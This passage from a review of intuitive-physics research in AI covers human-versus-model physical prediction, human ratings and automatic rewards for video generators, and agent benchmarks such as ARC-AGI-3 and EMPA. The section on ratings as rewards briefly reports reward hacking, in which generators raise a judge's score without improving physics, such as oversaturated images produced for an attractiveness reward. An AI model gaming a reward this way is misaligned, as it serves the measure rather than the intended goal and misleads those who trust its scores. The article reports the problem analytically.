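| Accuracy (%) | V-JEPA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6 | 63.8 |
| Containers | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| Draped cloth | 60.9 | 67.7 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9 | 87.7 |

People did better on dominoes, where one event has to set off the next. Li and colleagues suspect that people simulate what will happen, while the networks rely more on regularities in the visible scene. Their evidence is indirect. Features of the later outcome partly predicted where people and networks would disagree, while features visible in the opening seconds did not. But the outcome features are closely tied to the correct answer, and the researchers call the result suggestive. They also warn that some of the rolling videos are sensitive to how they were rendered.

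The videos that people found hard were only loosely the ones that V-JEPA 2 found hard, with a correlation of 0.38. On the videos that most people got wrong, people were right 30.7% of the time and V-JEPA 2, which was guessing, was right 50.4% of the time. The human score is far below chance, which means that these videos mislead people in a consistent direction. An expectation loss would train a network to give the same wrong answers, so it would also score below chance on these videos.

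Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Physion++, whose videos depend on properties not directly visible, such as mass, friction and elasticity. V-JEPA 2 scored 70.4%, and its disagreement with people rose to 50.1%, from 27.0% on Physion under the same procedure. Two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers would usually disagree at most half the time. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to people's, a model that is right 70% of the time would disagree with people this often only if they were right about half the time. The higher disagreement may therefore be due as much to how hard people find these videos as to the network. Li and colleagues present the result as supplementary because the videos and the procedure differ from the main test.

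### Ratings as a reward for video generators

For the Physion videos, a simulator supplies the true outcome. A video generator that invents a scene of a cup sliding off a shelf has no true outcome to compare with, because the scene never took place. Human judgement is an obvious substitute, and researchers use it in three steps:

1. People watch generated videos and rate whether the events are physically plausible.
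2. A smaller model, called a reward model or judge, learns to predict those ratings.
3. Further training adjusts the generator so that its videos score higher with the judge.

The ratings are a form of expectation data, and raters may reward a video that only looks right. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) list sources of error in such ratings, including tired raters, answering habits and the order of the videos. They recruited 459 people, gave each about 13 videos, and asked for separate scores on up to four physical laws instead of one overall impression. They also rewrote the generators' instructions so that, for example, a ball rolling across a table also reaches the edge and falls off. Without that addition, a video in which the ball stops on the table would look plausible, and raters could not tell whether the generator had got the fall right.

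Even careful ratings become risky once a generator is trained to maximise them, because it may learn to make videos that raise the judge's score without improving the physics, a problem known as reward hacking. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes image generators that produced oversaturated colours and extreme contrast when rewarded for attractiveness. It also reports that raters often disagree about the same pair of videos, and that judges trained on these inconsistent labels learn superficial shortcuts.

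Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed all three steps in *WorldModelBench*. They collected 67,000 labels from 65 people on the output of 14 generators, trained a 2-billion-parameter judge, and used its score to train the generator OpenSora. Their evidence for improvement is a set of sample videos that flicker less and follow instructions better, but neither change shows that the physics improved. The reward added up scores for instructions, picture quality and five physical laws, so a generator could raise the total without any gain in physics, and the researchers give no physics scores from before and after training. Their own ratings show that a generator can produce better-looking frames without better physics. Luma scored well above Mochi on the quality of single frames (0.81 against 0.63), while their physics scores were almost the same (4.13 and 4.14 out of 5).

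*RobotAPO* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers much better evidence. Its generator makes videos of a robot arm doing a task, and another system works out the arm's movements from the video so that a real robot can perform them. If an object in the video starts to move before the gripper touches it, the robot will get the timing wrong, however convincing the video looks.

They started with a generator already trained on robot footage and had it produce 40,000 videos. Another model ranked these, and human annotators worked down the list, two per video, neither seeing the other's answer. From 12,935 videos they collected 10,000 with a visible physical failure, such as a gripper passing through a cup or an object floating after release. The researchers then paired each failed video with a real recording of the same task from the same starting image. Training pushed the generator toward the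 recording and away from the failure:

loss = −log sigmoid(γ × (R(recording) − R(failure)))

R measures how much more accurately the generator now reconstructs a video than it did at the start, and γ sets how strongly the difference in R between the two videos counts. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two videos have the same R, and it falls toward 0 as the generator comes to favour the recording. A second module created new near-failures during training to keep the generator from memorising the 10,000 collected ones.

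A real robot succeeded in 64.7% of its attempts when it followed videos from the trained generator, compared with 33.3% for the generator before training and about 47% for the best of the other training methods. The videos clearly became more physically correct, at least for the contacts and movements that a robot needs.

It is less clear whether human expectation caused the gain. The preferred video in every pair was a real recording, so training moved the generator toward what happened. People identified the failures, and they are reliable at spotting errors such as a gripper inside a cup. The other video in each pair was generated, so some of the gain could also come from the output becoming more like real footage in general. The researchers acknowledge this difference between the videos. I think the result is good evidence for using people to detect violations of solidity and support,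 but little evidence for using their predictions about motion.

Ratings also help show what generators get wrong. In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on more than 12,000 ratings by four people with experience in robotics. They used it to score 13 generators, none of which had been trained on the judge. All 13 had their two lowest scores on contact (an object should move only when something moves it) and on support and motion. V-JEPA networks have a similar weakness in cases where one object has to affect another.

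### Rewards that need no human ratings

*Real Data Preference Optimization*, or *RDPO* (2025), builds its preference pairs automatically from real footage instead of using human raters, on the grounds that human ratings are expensive and especially hard to collect for physics. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) computes a reward from the measured motion in the generated video, for example by checking whether an object accelerates at a constant rate. Such a reward can't inherit errors in human judgement, but someone has to know the physical law and specify it.

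A video predictor can also score generated videos. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) rewards videos that a predictor can easily predict. Its human evaluation asked annotators about physics and visual quality separately, which is the right way to tell the two apart. As the experiments on prediction error would suggest, the method has a weakness, because some scenes are easy to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. A cup that stays rigid under a heavy weight may be easier to predict than one that crumples.

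Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, correct for this by measuring how predictable the scene is when nothing moves. They freeze individual frames of a video into still clips and compute

reward = error on the still clips − error on the video

As an invented example, suppose the rigid-cup video has an error of 0.20 and its still clips have an error of 0.15, while the crumpling-cup video has an error of 0.24 and its still clips 0.22. The rigid-cup video has the lower raw error. Subtracting each video's error from that of its still clips gives rewards of −0.05 for the rigid cup and −0.02 for the crumpling cup, so the crumpling cup has the higher corrected score. The full method also gives extra weight to small regions with large errors.

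Zhang and colleagues generated three videos for each starting image and kept the one with the highest reward. On Physics-IQ Verified, choosing at random scored 40.59, choosing by the uncorrected reward scored 42.88, and choosing by their corrected reward scored 44.47. The gain is small, but the benchmark compares each video with a film of the real event rather than relying on raters' judgements of plausibility.

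### Should a machine copy human errors?

The best argument for training a machine on people's expectations is that people act on them. Someone who thinks a balanced load is about to topple will step back or reach out to steady it, and a robot working nearby has to anticipate that movement. Gizdov and colleagues argue that a machine with exact shapes may mispredict people for this reason. Predicting people's movements therefore calls for an expectation loss rather than a correct physics model. Similarly, a robot that stacks boxes where people walk should choose an arrangement that is stable and also looks stable.

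A weaker argument for training on people's expectations is that human shortcuts work well. Rough shapes take less computation than exact ones, and the model trained on human answers handled photographs of towers better than the one trained on actual outcomes. But designers can use rough shapes without copying people, as ADEPT does with slabs and ellipsoids, and the result on photographs comes from a single study with 100 images.

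The simplest argument against training a machine on human expectations is that a gripper has to close where the object is. The belief that a ball will keep curving after it leaves a curved tube is no use for catching the ball. On the Physion videos that mislead most people, a model that exactly copied human expectations would be right less than a third of the time.

People's errors also vary with how a problem is presented, so the questionnaire's design partly determines which errors the machine will learn. The cost of collecting human labels matters too, and it varies widely. The 10,000 yes-or-no answers about towers cost a few hundred dollars at most, while labelling the 2,000 videos in PhyGround took 459 people. For the towers, a simulator gives the correct answers at almost no cost, so human labels make sense only if the goal is to match human judgement.

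Most of this disagreement disappears if a machine keeps its two predictions separate, using a dynamics model to plan its grip and a model of human expectation to guess what the person beside it will do. Training one output on both losses, as in the weighted sum, makes both predictions less accurate wherever people are wrong. In one case, an expectation loss might still help a machine that works alone, when true outcomes are scarce and human judgements are plentiful. The judgements can then roughly substitute for true outcomes, though they are more reliable about whether a cup can pass through a table than about where a thrown ball will land.

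## Can systems that know how objects behave act on that knowledge?

Infants look longer when a drawbridge seems to pass through a box hidden behind it, months before they will lift a cloth to get a hidden toy. Machines may also be able to detect impossible events without being able to act on what they know about objects.

A test like IntPhys gives a system finished events to compare, but an agent that wants a ball in a cup gets none. It has to come up with throws, work out where each would land, and choose one:

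- recognising: is this event possible?
- acting: which action *a* makes P(goal | present state, *a*) largest?

Knowing which events are physically possible is less help in choosing actions than one might expect. When an agent tries to throw a ball into a cup, for example, almost every miss is physically possible. A ball that lands two centimetres to the left violates no principle of permanence, solidity or gravity. An agent that knows only those principles can rule out sending the ball through the side of the cup, but it still has to avoid all the ordinary misses.

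An agent can also reach a goal without predicting well if it gets enough tries. If each try independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. So we can't tell from a success rate alone whether an agent predicted the result.

### A puzzle that needs prediction and action

Kelsey Allen, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum designed the Virtual Tools game, published in 2020, to study how people use objects to reach a goal. The player sees a flat scene of balls, blocks and ramps and has to get, say, a red ball into a green container. The player picks one of three tools of different shapes and places it in any free spot. The objects then move under gravity, and the player can't intervene. If the ball misses, the scene resets and the player tries again.

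Suppose the ball sits on a table and the container stands on the floor to its right. A tool dropped on the left side of the ball will knock it to the right. A tool dropped too far left hits the table instead, and one that is too heavy sends the ball over the container. An agent needs to know that balls fall and tools are solid, but that is far from enough to choose the right tool and where to drop it.

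Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum's model of how people solve these puzzles has three parts, which give it the name "sample, simulate, update":

1. **Sample.** The model proposes placements. It favours spots near objects that can move, since a tool dropped in an empty corner changes nothing. This preference is a prior about objects.
2. **Simulate.** It runs each proposal through a physics engine with some random noise, much as in Battaglia and colleagues' account of falling towers, and scores the proposal by how near the ball gets to the goal.
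3. **Update.** If a proposal looks good enough, the model tries it in the game. Results from the game and from the simulations both shift its later proposals toward placements that did well.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ball reaches the container in six of ten simulated runs when the tool lands on its left edge, in one of ten when the tool lands on its centre, and in none when it lands on the right. The model tries the left edge. If the real ball overshoots, the model keeps proposing placements near the left edge, but more often with a lighter tool.

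Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum reported that versions of their model missing one of its three parts resembled people less than the full model did. *Solving Physics Puzzles by Reasoning about Paths* (2020), which describes a neural network for similar puzzles, attributes to them the proposal that people solve physical problems flexibly because they can imagine the effects of actions they are considering. An agent can fail at any of the three steps. It may never think of the useful placement, misjudge where the ball will go, or learn nothing from a miss. Tests in which an agent only watches objects mainly measure the second step.

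The US defence research agency DARPA included both watching and acting tests in Machine Common Sense, a programme it announced in 2018. One strand aimed to build a system that would learn about objects, places and agents from experience and match what psychologists had measured in children up to 18 months old. The watching tests used the violation-of-expectation method on simulated scenes. In the acting tests, the system controlled an agent in a simulated room and had to find and pick up a ball that might be inside a closed container. Object permanence matters in both kinds of test, but an agent that never opens the container may have lost track of the ball or may just be bad at opening containers. Psychologists have long had a similar disagreement about why young infants don't search for an object hidden under a cloth in Piaget's test.

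### Physical puzzles for vision language models

Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepPHY*, tried to keep such side difficulties small. They gathered six existing physics simulators and games and adapted them for vision language models:

| Environment | What the model does | Tasks | Attempts or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | Places one ball to set off a chain of events | 1,000 | 10 |
| I-PHYRE | Removes blocks at chosen moments | 40 | 10 |
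| Kinetix | Switches motors and thrusters | 74 | 16 |
| Pooltool | Chooses the speed and spin of a pool shot | 100 | 15 |
| Angry Birds | Sets the angle and power of a launch | 34 | One per bird |
| Cut the Rope | Cuts ropes, pops bubbles, taps air cushions | 88 | 10 |

Vision language models are poor at naming exact coordinates, so Xu and colleagues replaced most of the fine controls with short lists of options. In PHYRE, for example, the model picks one of 25 grid cells and one of five ball sizes. Xu and colleagues also numbered the movable parts in several of the games, so that a model would not fail merely because it couldn't find them.

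Because agents choose their actions from a menu, random guessing can score well. PHYRE's menu has 25 × 5 = 125 choices. If three of them solve a puzzle, an agent that tries ten different ones at random will find a solution 22% of the time. A coarse grid may also leave out the only placement that works, in which case an agent can't solve the puzzle however well it understands the physics. Xu and colleagues ran a program that acts at random for comparison, and any score on the benchmark should be compared with that program's score.

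One study tested 17 models, none newer than June 2025, with two kinds of prompt. One asked only for an action, and the other also asked what the action would change. The study found that even the best models struggled to turn physics knowledge they could state in words into precise control. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs*, which uses puzzles designed for people, suggests this may be because people learn physical laws by seeing, moving and touching things, whereas these models seem to have learned them from text.

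The scores are out of date, because multimodal models have since gained about 20 points on IntPhys 2. They also don't show which step failed. A model that misses with ten balls might predict the bounces poorly, or it might predict them well but have no useful way to search through the 125 options.

### Learning the rules before knowing the goal

DeepPHY gives the model its goal from the start and lets it work toward that goal by trial and error. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, object that high scores on tests of this type may come from memorised routines. To find out whether an agent had learned how its surroundings work, they separated the learning from the goal.

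Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small worlds drawn on grids. Each contains objects made of coloured cells that follow rules the player doesn't know. First the player explores. There is no score and no time limit, and the player can reset the world at any moment to check a hunch. When the player decides to move on, one of three tests follows:

- **Masked-frame prediction.** The player sees a sequence with parts hidden and fills in the hidden part of the last frame.
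- **Change detection.** The world's rules change at some point, and the player reports the first step at which something happens that the old rules would not have produced.
- **Planning.** The player gives a series of actions that turns the present layout into a target layout.

The player knows in advance which type of test is coming, but not its details. There are three tests for each of 43 worlds, making 129 problems.

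In a hypothetical world, each click drops a grey block and the blocks pile up. After a minute of clicking around, a player can tell how high a pile hidden behind a screen is (masked-frame prediction), notice if a block sinks into the one below (change detection), and build a staircase on request (planning). An agent that had only memorised how to build staircases would fail the first two tests. Change detection resembles the violation-of-expectation method, except that the player must first learn what is normal in this world.

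Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five frontier models. The people did substantially better, which the researchers attributed to differences in how people and models explored and how they revised their hypotheses when the evidence went against them. Those are the first and last parts of the Virtual Tools account, and neither is knowledge of objects. The blocks in these worlds can also follow rules that no real block follows, so a player who relies too much on ordinary expectations will do badly.

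### ARC-AGI-3: games that assume only core knowledge

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the best-known test of this sort, a set of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell, and is not told the rules or even the goal.

The designers assumed only core knowledge. This includes knowing that objects hold together, persist, move, collide and hide one another, and that some pursue goals. It also covers symmetry, the inside and outside of shapes, and the gravity, momentum and bouncing that a game may have. The games exclude letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things, and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy introduction. The designers required that a program pressing keys at random for a million steps beat none of the later levels.

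Ten members of the public tried each game, in person and without instructions. A game qualified if at least two of them finished every level, so the Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one. Many players didn't finish the games they tried.

The score measures how few actions an agent needs. For each level, the Foundation ranked the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and used the middle one as the baseline, *h*. If the agent takes *a* actions, then

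level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. Here is a five-level game with invented numbers:

| Level | Baseline actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 |
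| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 |

game score = (1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

The agent finished three of the five levels but scored only 15%, because it was slow on two of those three and never reached the levels that count most. The score for a game is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15, or 40%. The total score is the average over all games.

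Squaring sharply lowers the scores of agents that search blindly, so an agent that tries everything may finish a game and still score next to nothing. However, an agent or a person can work through thousands of imagined moves between two real ones without losing a point. The score is therefore a fair measure of how much experience an agent needs, but not of how much computing it does.

### From under 1% to 100%

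When the Foundation launched the games in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Finishing only the first level of a five-level game at the human pace earns 1/15, or 6.7%, so a score of 0.5% is equivalent to doing that in about one game out of 13.

The Foundation already had evidence against the idea that the models lacked core knowledge. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with the plain interface and 97.1% with a harness built by a team at Duke University. A harness is the software that relays moves to a model and stores what has happened. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with both. Since better record-keeping let it solve the first game, the model evidently could see the objects there and work out what they do.

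OpenAI found a similar effect in July, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and the software condensed long histories instead of running out of room. With these changes, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

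The Foundation now reports two scores. With the standard harness, a model gets only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning and can condense its history. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for the other three models from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results that the Foundation released on 4 December:

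| Score (%) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score by mid-November. Smaller systems have also improved a lot. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the Foundation's open competition, using an open model on a single graphics card with no internet access. The agent tries short bursts of moves and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and ruled out. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games.

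Frontier models now beat the human baseline on the Foundation's measure. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The baseline is fairly demanding because it covers only the people who finished the level. But the best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the Foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

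GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact notes on where things were, what each control did and which moves came next. One note recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. In a separate setup where it could run code, the model played a maze game with guards and moving patrols by writing a program for each part of the game. One program compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen, so prediction and action were closely linked in this setup.

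Developers may have trained their models on similar games between March and September. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. But it made the private games different from the public ones, which limits how much such training would help, and an agent can't have memorised the solution to a game it has never seen.

The stronger limit is that the games, as ARC Prize notes, are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals. An agent can write down the rule "a block moves one cell when pushed" and always rely on it, but nobody can predict with that certainty where a dropped spoon will come to rest.

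### Right action, wrong prediction

*LEAF* (2026) tests multimodal agents that control a robot directly, on tasks with a physical problem that is not obvious at first. In one task, a transparent lid covers the object. In another, the box that looks the right size is slightly too small. In a third, a weighted card tips off its shelf, and in a fourth, an empty carton buckles under a load. After each trial, the agent is told whether it succeeded or failed and can try again.

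The agents mostly did the same thing again. In 36 attempts at the task with the lid, no agent removed it. They may not have seen the lid, since it is transparent. Poor visibility is less likely to explain the results with the card and the carton, where the failure was plain to see but the agents still repeated the choice that caused it in roughly 90% of their later attempts. One of the four models was GPT-6 Astra, which did very well at revising its ideas about unfamiliar grid games.

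These figures come from only four tasks, and an agent told only whether it succeeded or failed has little to learn from. Even so, the failure is easy to locate in the Virtual Tools account. The agent proposes an action, the action fails, and the agent proposes it again, whereas a person who has watched a box collapse under a pan doesn't put the pan back on it. Perhaps the agent attributes the failure to its aim rather than to the carton.

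In *Acting Without Knowing* (December 2026), Kelsey Allen returns to puzzles of the Virtual Tools type, this time with multimodal models as the players. Each model places a tool in a scene and revises the placement after seeing what happened. It must also predict the effects of its own placements, and then of placements it did not propose. Earlier benchmarks usually tested planning, prediction and transfer separately, so a model that was good at one and bad at another could go unnoticed.

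The models sometimes solved the puzzles, meeting a variety of goals, but they often predicted the consequences of their successful actions inaccurately. Their predictions for placements they had chosen themselves were weak and inconsistent, and their predictions for new placements were only partly right and less consistent than people's. How closely the three abilities were related also varied between models.

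Steering by feedback could produce this pattern. A player who sees the ball fall short can move the tool a little and look again, which takes a sense of which way to move it but no real forecast. Alternatively, a model may predict well enough to act but not well enough to answer questions about the details. A player can know that a tool on the left edge will send the ball rightward without knowing how many times the ball will bounce. Allen's result doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two would call for different remedies.

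Whether an agent predicts outcomes or only reacts to feedback matters most when it gets a single try. An agent that relies on feedback will do fine in a game that resets after every miss, but much worse when handling a full glass at the edge of a shelf. A benchmark that counts only solved puzzles does not distinguish between these agents, so Allen argues that benchmarks should score planning, prediction and transfer on the same tasks.

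## Do object priors help an agent learn a new task faster?

An agent that already expects things to fall and to block one another has less to discover in a new game, so it should need fewer tries. People pick up an Atari-style game in a few minutes, while programs that learn by trial and error alone take tens or even hundreds of hours, according to Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. This gap is consistent with priors helping, but people also differ from programs in memory and planning. To tell how much the priors help, researchers have to take them away from people or add them to programs.

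### Taking priors away from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how people play a video game when their prior knowledge of objects doesn't help. They built a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, fetches a key and opens a door. They then redrew it so that familiar cues no longer helped, but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to finish quickly with the arrow keys.

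| Version | What changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Meaning hidden | Plain blocks replace the key, door, enemy, spikes and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Meaning reversed | Dangers look like treats, ladders look like fire | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden | Coloured blocks everywhere, most of them dummies | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Affordances hidden | Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
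| Similarity hidden | The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Odd ladders | Climbing takes alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Gravity sideways | The whole screen turns by 90 degrees | About 3 | More than original |
| Keys reversed | Left moves right, up moves down | About 3 | More than original |
| All object cues hidden | Objects, meaning, affordances and similarity | 20 | 40 |

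An affordance is what a thing visibly allows you to do, as a platform allows you to stand on it.

Dubey and colleagues rank the priors by how much performance suffered when each was removed. The most important is the expectation that distinct things are worth visiting, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. Priors about meaning and affordances come next, with roughly equal effects, and knowing how to work a particular object comes last. They point out that infants acquire these abilities in about the same order.

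The top two versions, which hid objects and similarity, have almost identical times and differ clearly only in deaths. Each also overlaps with a simpler version, because hiding objects also hid their meaning, and hiding similarity also hid affordances. Subtracting the simpler version's time from each leaves 3.4 extra minutes for objects and 2.9 for similarity.

When the objects' meaning was hidden, people partly lost their ability to guess the goal. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, compared with 42 of 120 people when the meaning was hidden.

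Turning gravity sideways slowed players by only about a minute, no more than swapping the arrow keys did. This small effect may reflect the game more than the general value of knowing physics, because the game never requires players to remember a hidden object, and a player who has fallen once knows which way things fall.

The study doesn't show that a machine would gain from the same priors. Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for such agents. Hiding meaning, objects or affordances made no significant difference to the agent, which suggests that people slowed down because they lost their priors, not because the pictures had become harder to process. Hiding similarity nearly doubled the agent's learning time, probably because its convolutional network already treats similar patches alike. These averages cover only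 successful runs. An agent without priors loses nothing when the cues disappear, but that doesn't mean adding priors would speed it up. In the smaller game with its original graphics, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million, but priors are only one of the differences between them that could explain the gap.

### EMPA: a game-player with a theory

Tsividis and colleagues put priors in. Their agent, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), works in a cycle:

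1. **Perceive.** EMPA receives a list of objects with their colours, positions and contacts. It never sees the screen image.
2. **Model.** It looks for a description of the game in three parts: how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. It has no initial preference among descriptions and scores them by Bayes' rule:

   P(description | events) ∝ P(events | description) × P(description)

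3. **Explore.** It sets itself the goal of causing any contact between two kinds of object that it has not yet seen.
4. **Plan.** It simulates sequences of moves, favours those that bring it closer to a goal, and follows the best one. If its own position or that of a nearby danger differs from the forecast, it plans again.

EMPA can learn a rule from one contact. Suppose it gives equal probability to "blue blocks stop me" and "I pick up blue blocks", then touches a blue block, which disappears. If the second rule gives this event a probability of 0.99 and the first gives it 0.01 (invented numbers), the probability of the second rule rises from 50% to 99%. This is why EMPA, like people, touches a deadly object only a handful of times.

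The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, drawn as plain coloured blocks so that appearance gave nothing away. They measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, so its κ is above 0.005. DDQN, a deep network that learns from screen images which key press brings the most reward, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and won no others within a million steps. Counting only those 250,000 steps, its κ is (2/5) × (2/250,000) = 0.0000032, more than 1,500 times lower. Across all 90 games, EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79, while DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67.

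These ratios are a poor measure of how much object knowledge helps. EMPA writes its descriptions in part of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), the language the games are written in. The researchers also told it which object it controlled and which objects were walls. DDQN received only a 64 × 64 image and had to learn everything else. It was also still acting mostly at random during the first thousand steps, within which people usually finish. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge this and present DDQN as a way to gauge the size of the gap rather than as a competing method.

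I find the trimmed versions of EMPA more informative than its comparison with DDQN, because they all have the same knowledge of objects. When EMPA kept its object model but explored with random moves instead of planned ones, it failed on many games, about as often as DDQN. Removing its planning aids also made it fail more often. Knowing about objects therefore helped little until the agent used that knowledge to decide what to try, which fits the prior that Dubey and colleagues ranked first.

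Agents no longer need a hand-written game language. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on twelve games of the same type. The models received colours and grid positions as text, with general hints about such games but not the rules. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of the levels, EMPA 64%, DDQN 28% and the smallest Qwen model 11%. People solved 75%, but the conditions differed because people originally moved on after a minute whether or not they had won. Seven of the eight models matched people's distribution of steps before a first win more closely than EMPA did.

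After a first win, people took a median of 32 steps to win again and EMPA took 34, but the models took 45 to 88, often because they repeated their first winning route, detours included. The models also had priors from their training text, which Botos and colleagues acknowledge they can't control for. The result shows that a learner can get useful priors from a source other than a designer, but it is unknown how much of the help came from priors about objects.

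### Five categories and a table

Jaiswal and Srivastava (2024), in *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors*, tried something much cruder than a theory of the game. Their agent starts from a ready-made list of objects and proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the object it controls. That object should look unlike the others. If several candidates remain, it should be the one that stays on screen, and if that doesn't settle it, the one that moves consistently when the agent presses a key.
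2. It sorts everything else into static things, moving things that are good to touch, moving things that are bad to touch, and its own bullets.
3. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each state and corrects an entry after every move:

   new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × best Q in the next state − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ the weight of later rewards. The categories define the state *s*, so a red enemy and a green enemy, each two columns to the left, give the same state. What the agent learns from one applies immediately to the other.

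The researchers compared it with DQN, an image-based network of the same family as DDQN, after a million steps of training:

| Score (1 = maximum) | Random play | DQN | Object categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging falling enemies | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Dodging and collecting food | −0.33 | −0.23 | 0.57 |
| Driving through traffic | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Space Invaders | 0.27 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

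Again the baseline had less help. The researchers supplied the object list and the categories and fitted the state to each game, while DQN worked from images. A fairer baseline would have been a Q-learner given the same object list but not the categories.

The prior speeds up learning by leaving out information, but sometimes the agent needs what was left out. In the food game, the agent's state covered only four positions on either side, so it often ran out of time before finding enough food. Widening the view to 25 positions made the table too large to learn.

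### AXIOM: learning the objects too

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that starts from pixels, as its rivals do. It consists of four mixture models, each of which explains data as coming from one of several components:

1. One groups pixels into blobs, each with a position, a colour and a size.
2. Another sorts the blobs into types by colour and shape.
3. A third holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, which all objects share. Each motion is a linear rule: next state = D × present state + b.
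4. The last decides which motion applies and what reward to expect, from the object's type, its distance from the nearest other object, and the agent's action.

AXIOM adds a component when no existing one explains a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames, it tries merging components and keeps a merger if the simpler model predicts better by AXIOM's own criterion. It chooses actions by simulating many possible futures and favouring those predicted to bring reward or new information.

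Its developers built ten simple games and gave each agent 10,000 steps, or under three minutes of play at 60 steps a second. They compared it with BBF, which learns action values directly, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model without built-in objects.

| Total reward, average of 10 runs (± spread) | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 |
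| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 |

AXIOM was far ahead of both rivals on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, but it did worse than BBF on Drive and had the lowest average on Cross. These results don't quite support its developers' claim that it matched or beat both rivals on every game. The rivals' scores improved with more play, so AXIOM's advantage is in how fast it learns.

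"Minutes" refers to playing time, not computing time. At the measured times per step, a run of 10,000 steps takes AXIOM about 45 to 92 minutes on one graphics card, compared with about 23 minutes for BBF and nearly three hours for DreamerV3.

This is the fairest of the three comparisons, but it still favours AXIOM. Its developers concede that they engineered the core priors. They also designed the games, in which single-colour shapes move smoothly and rarely interact, much as AXIOM assumes.

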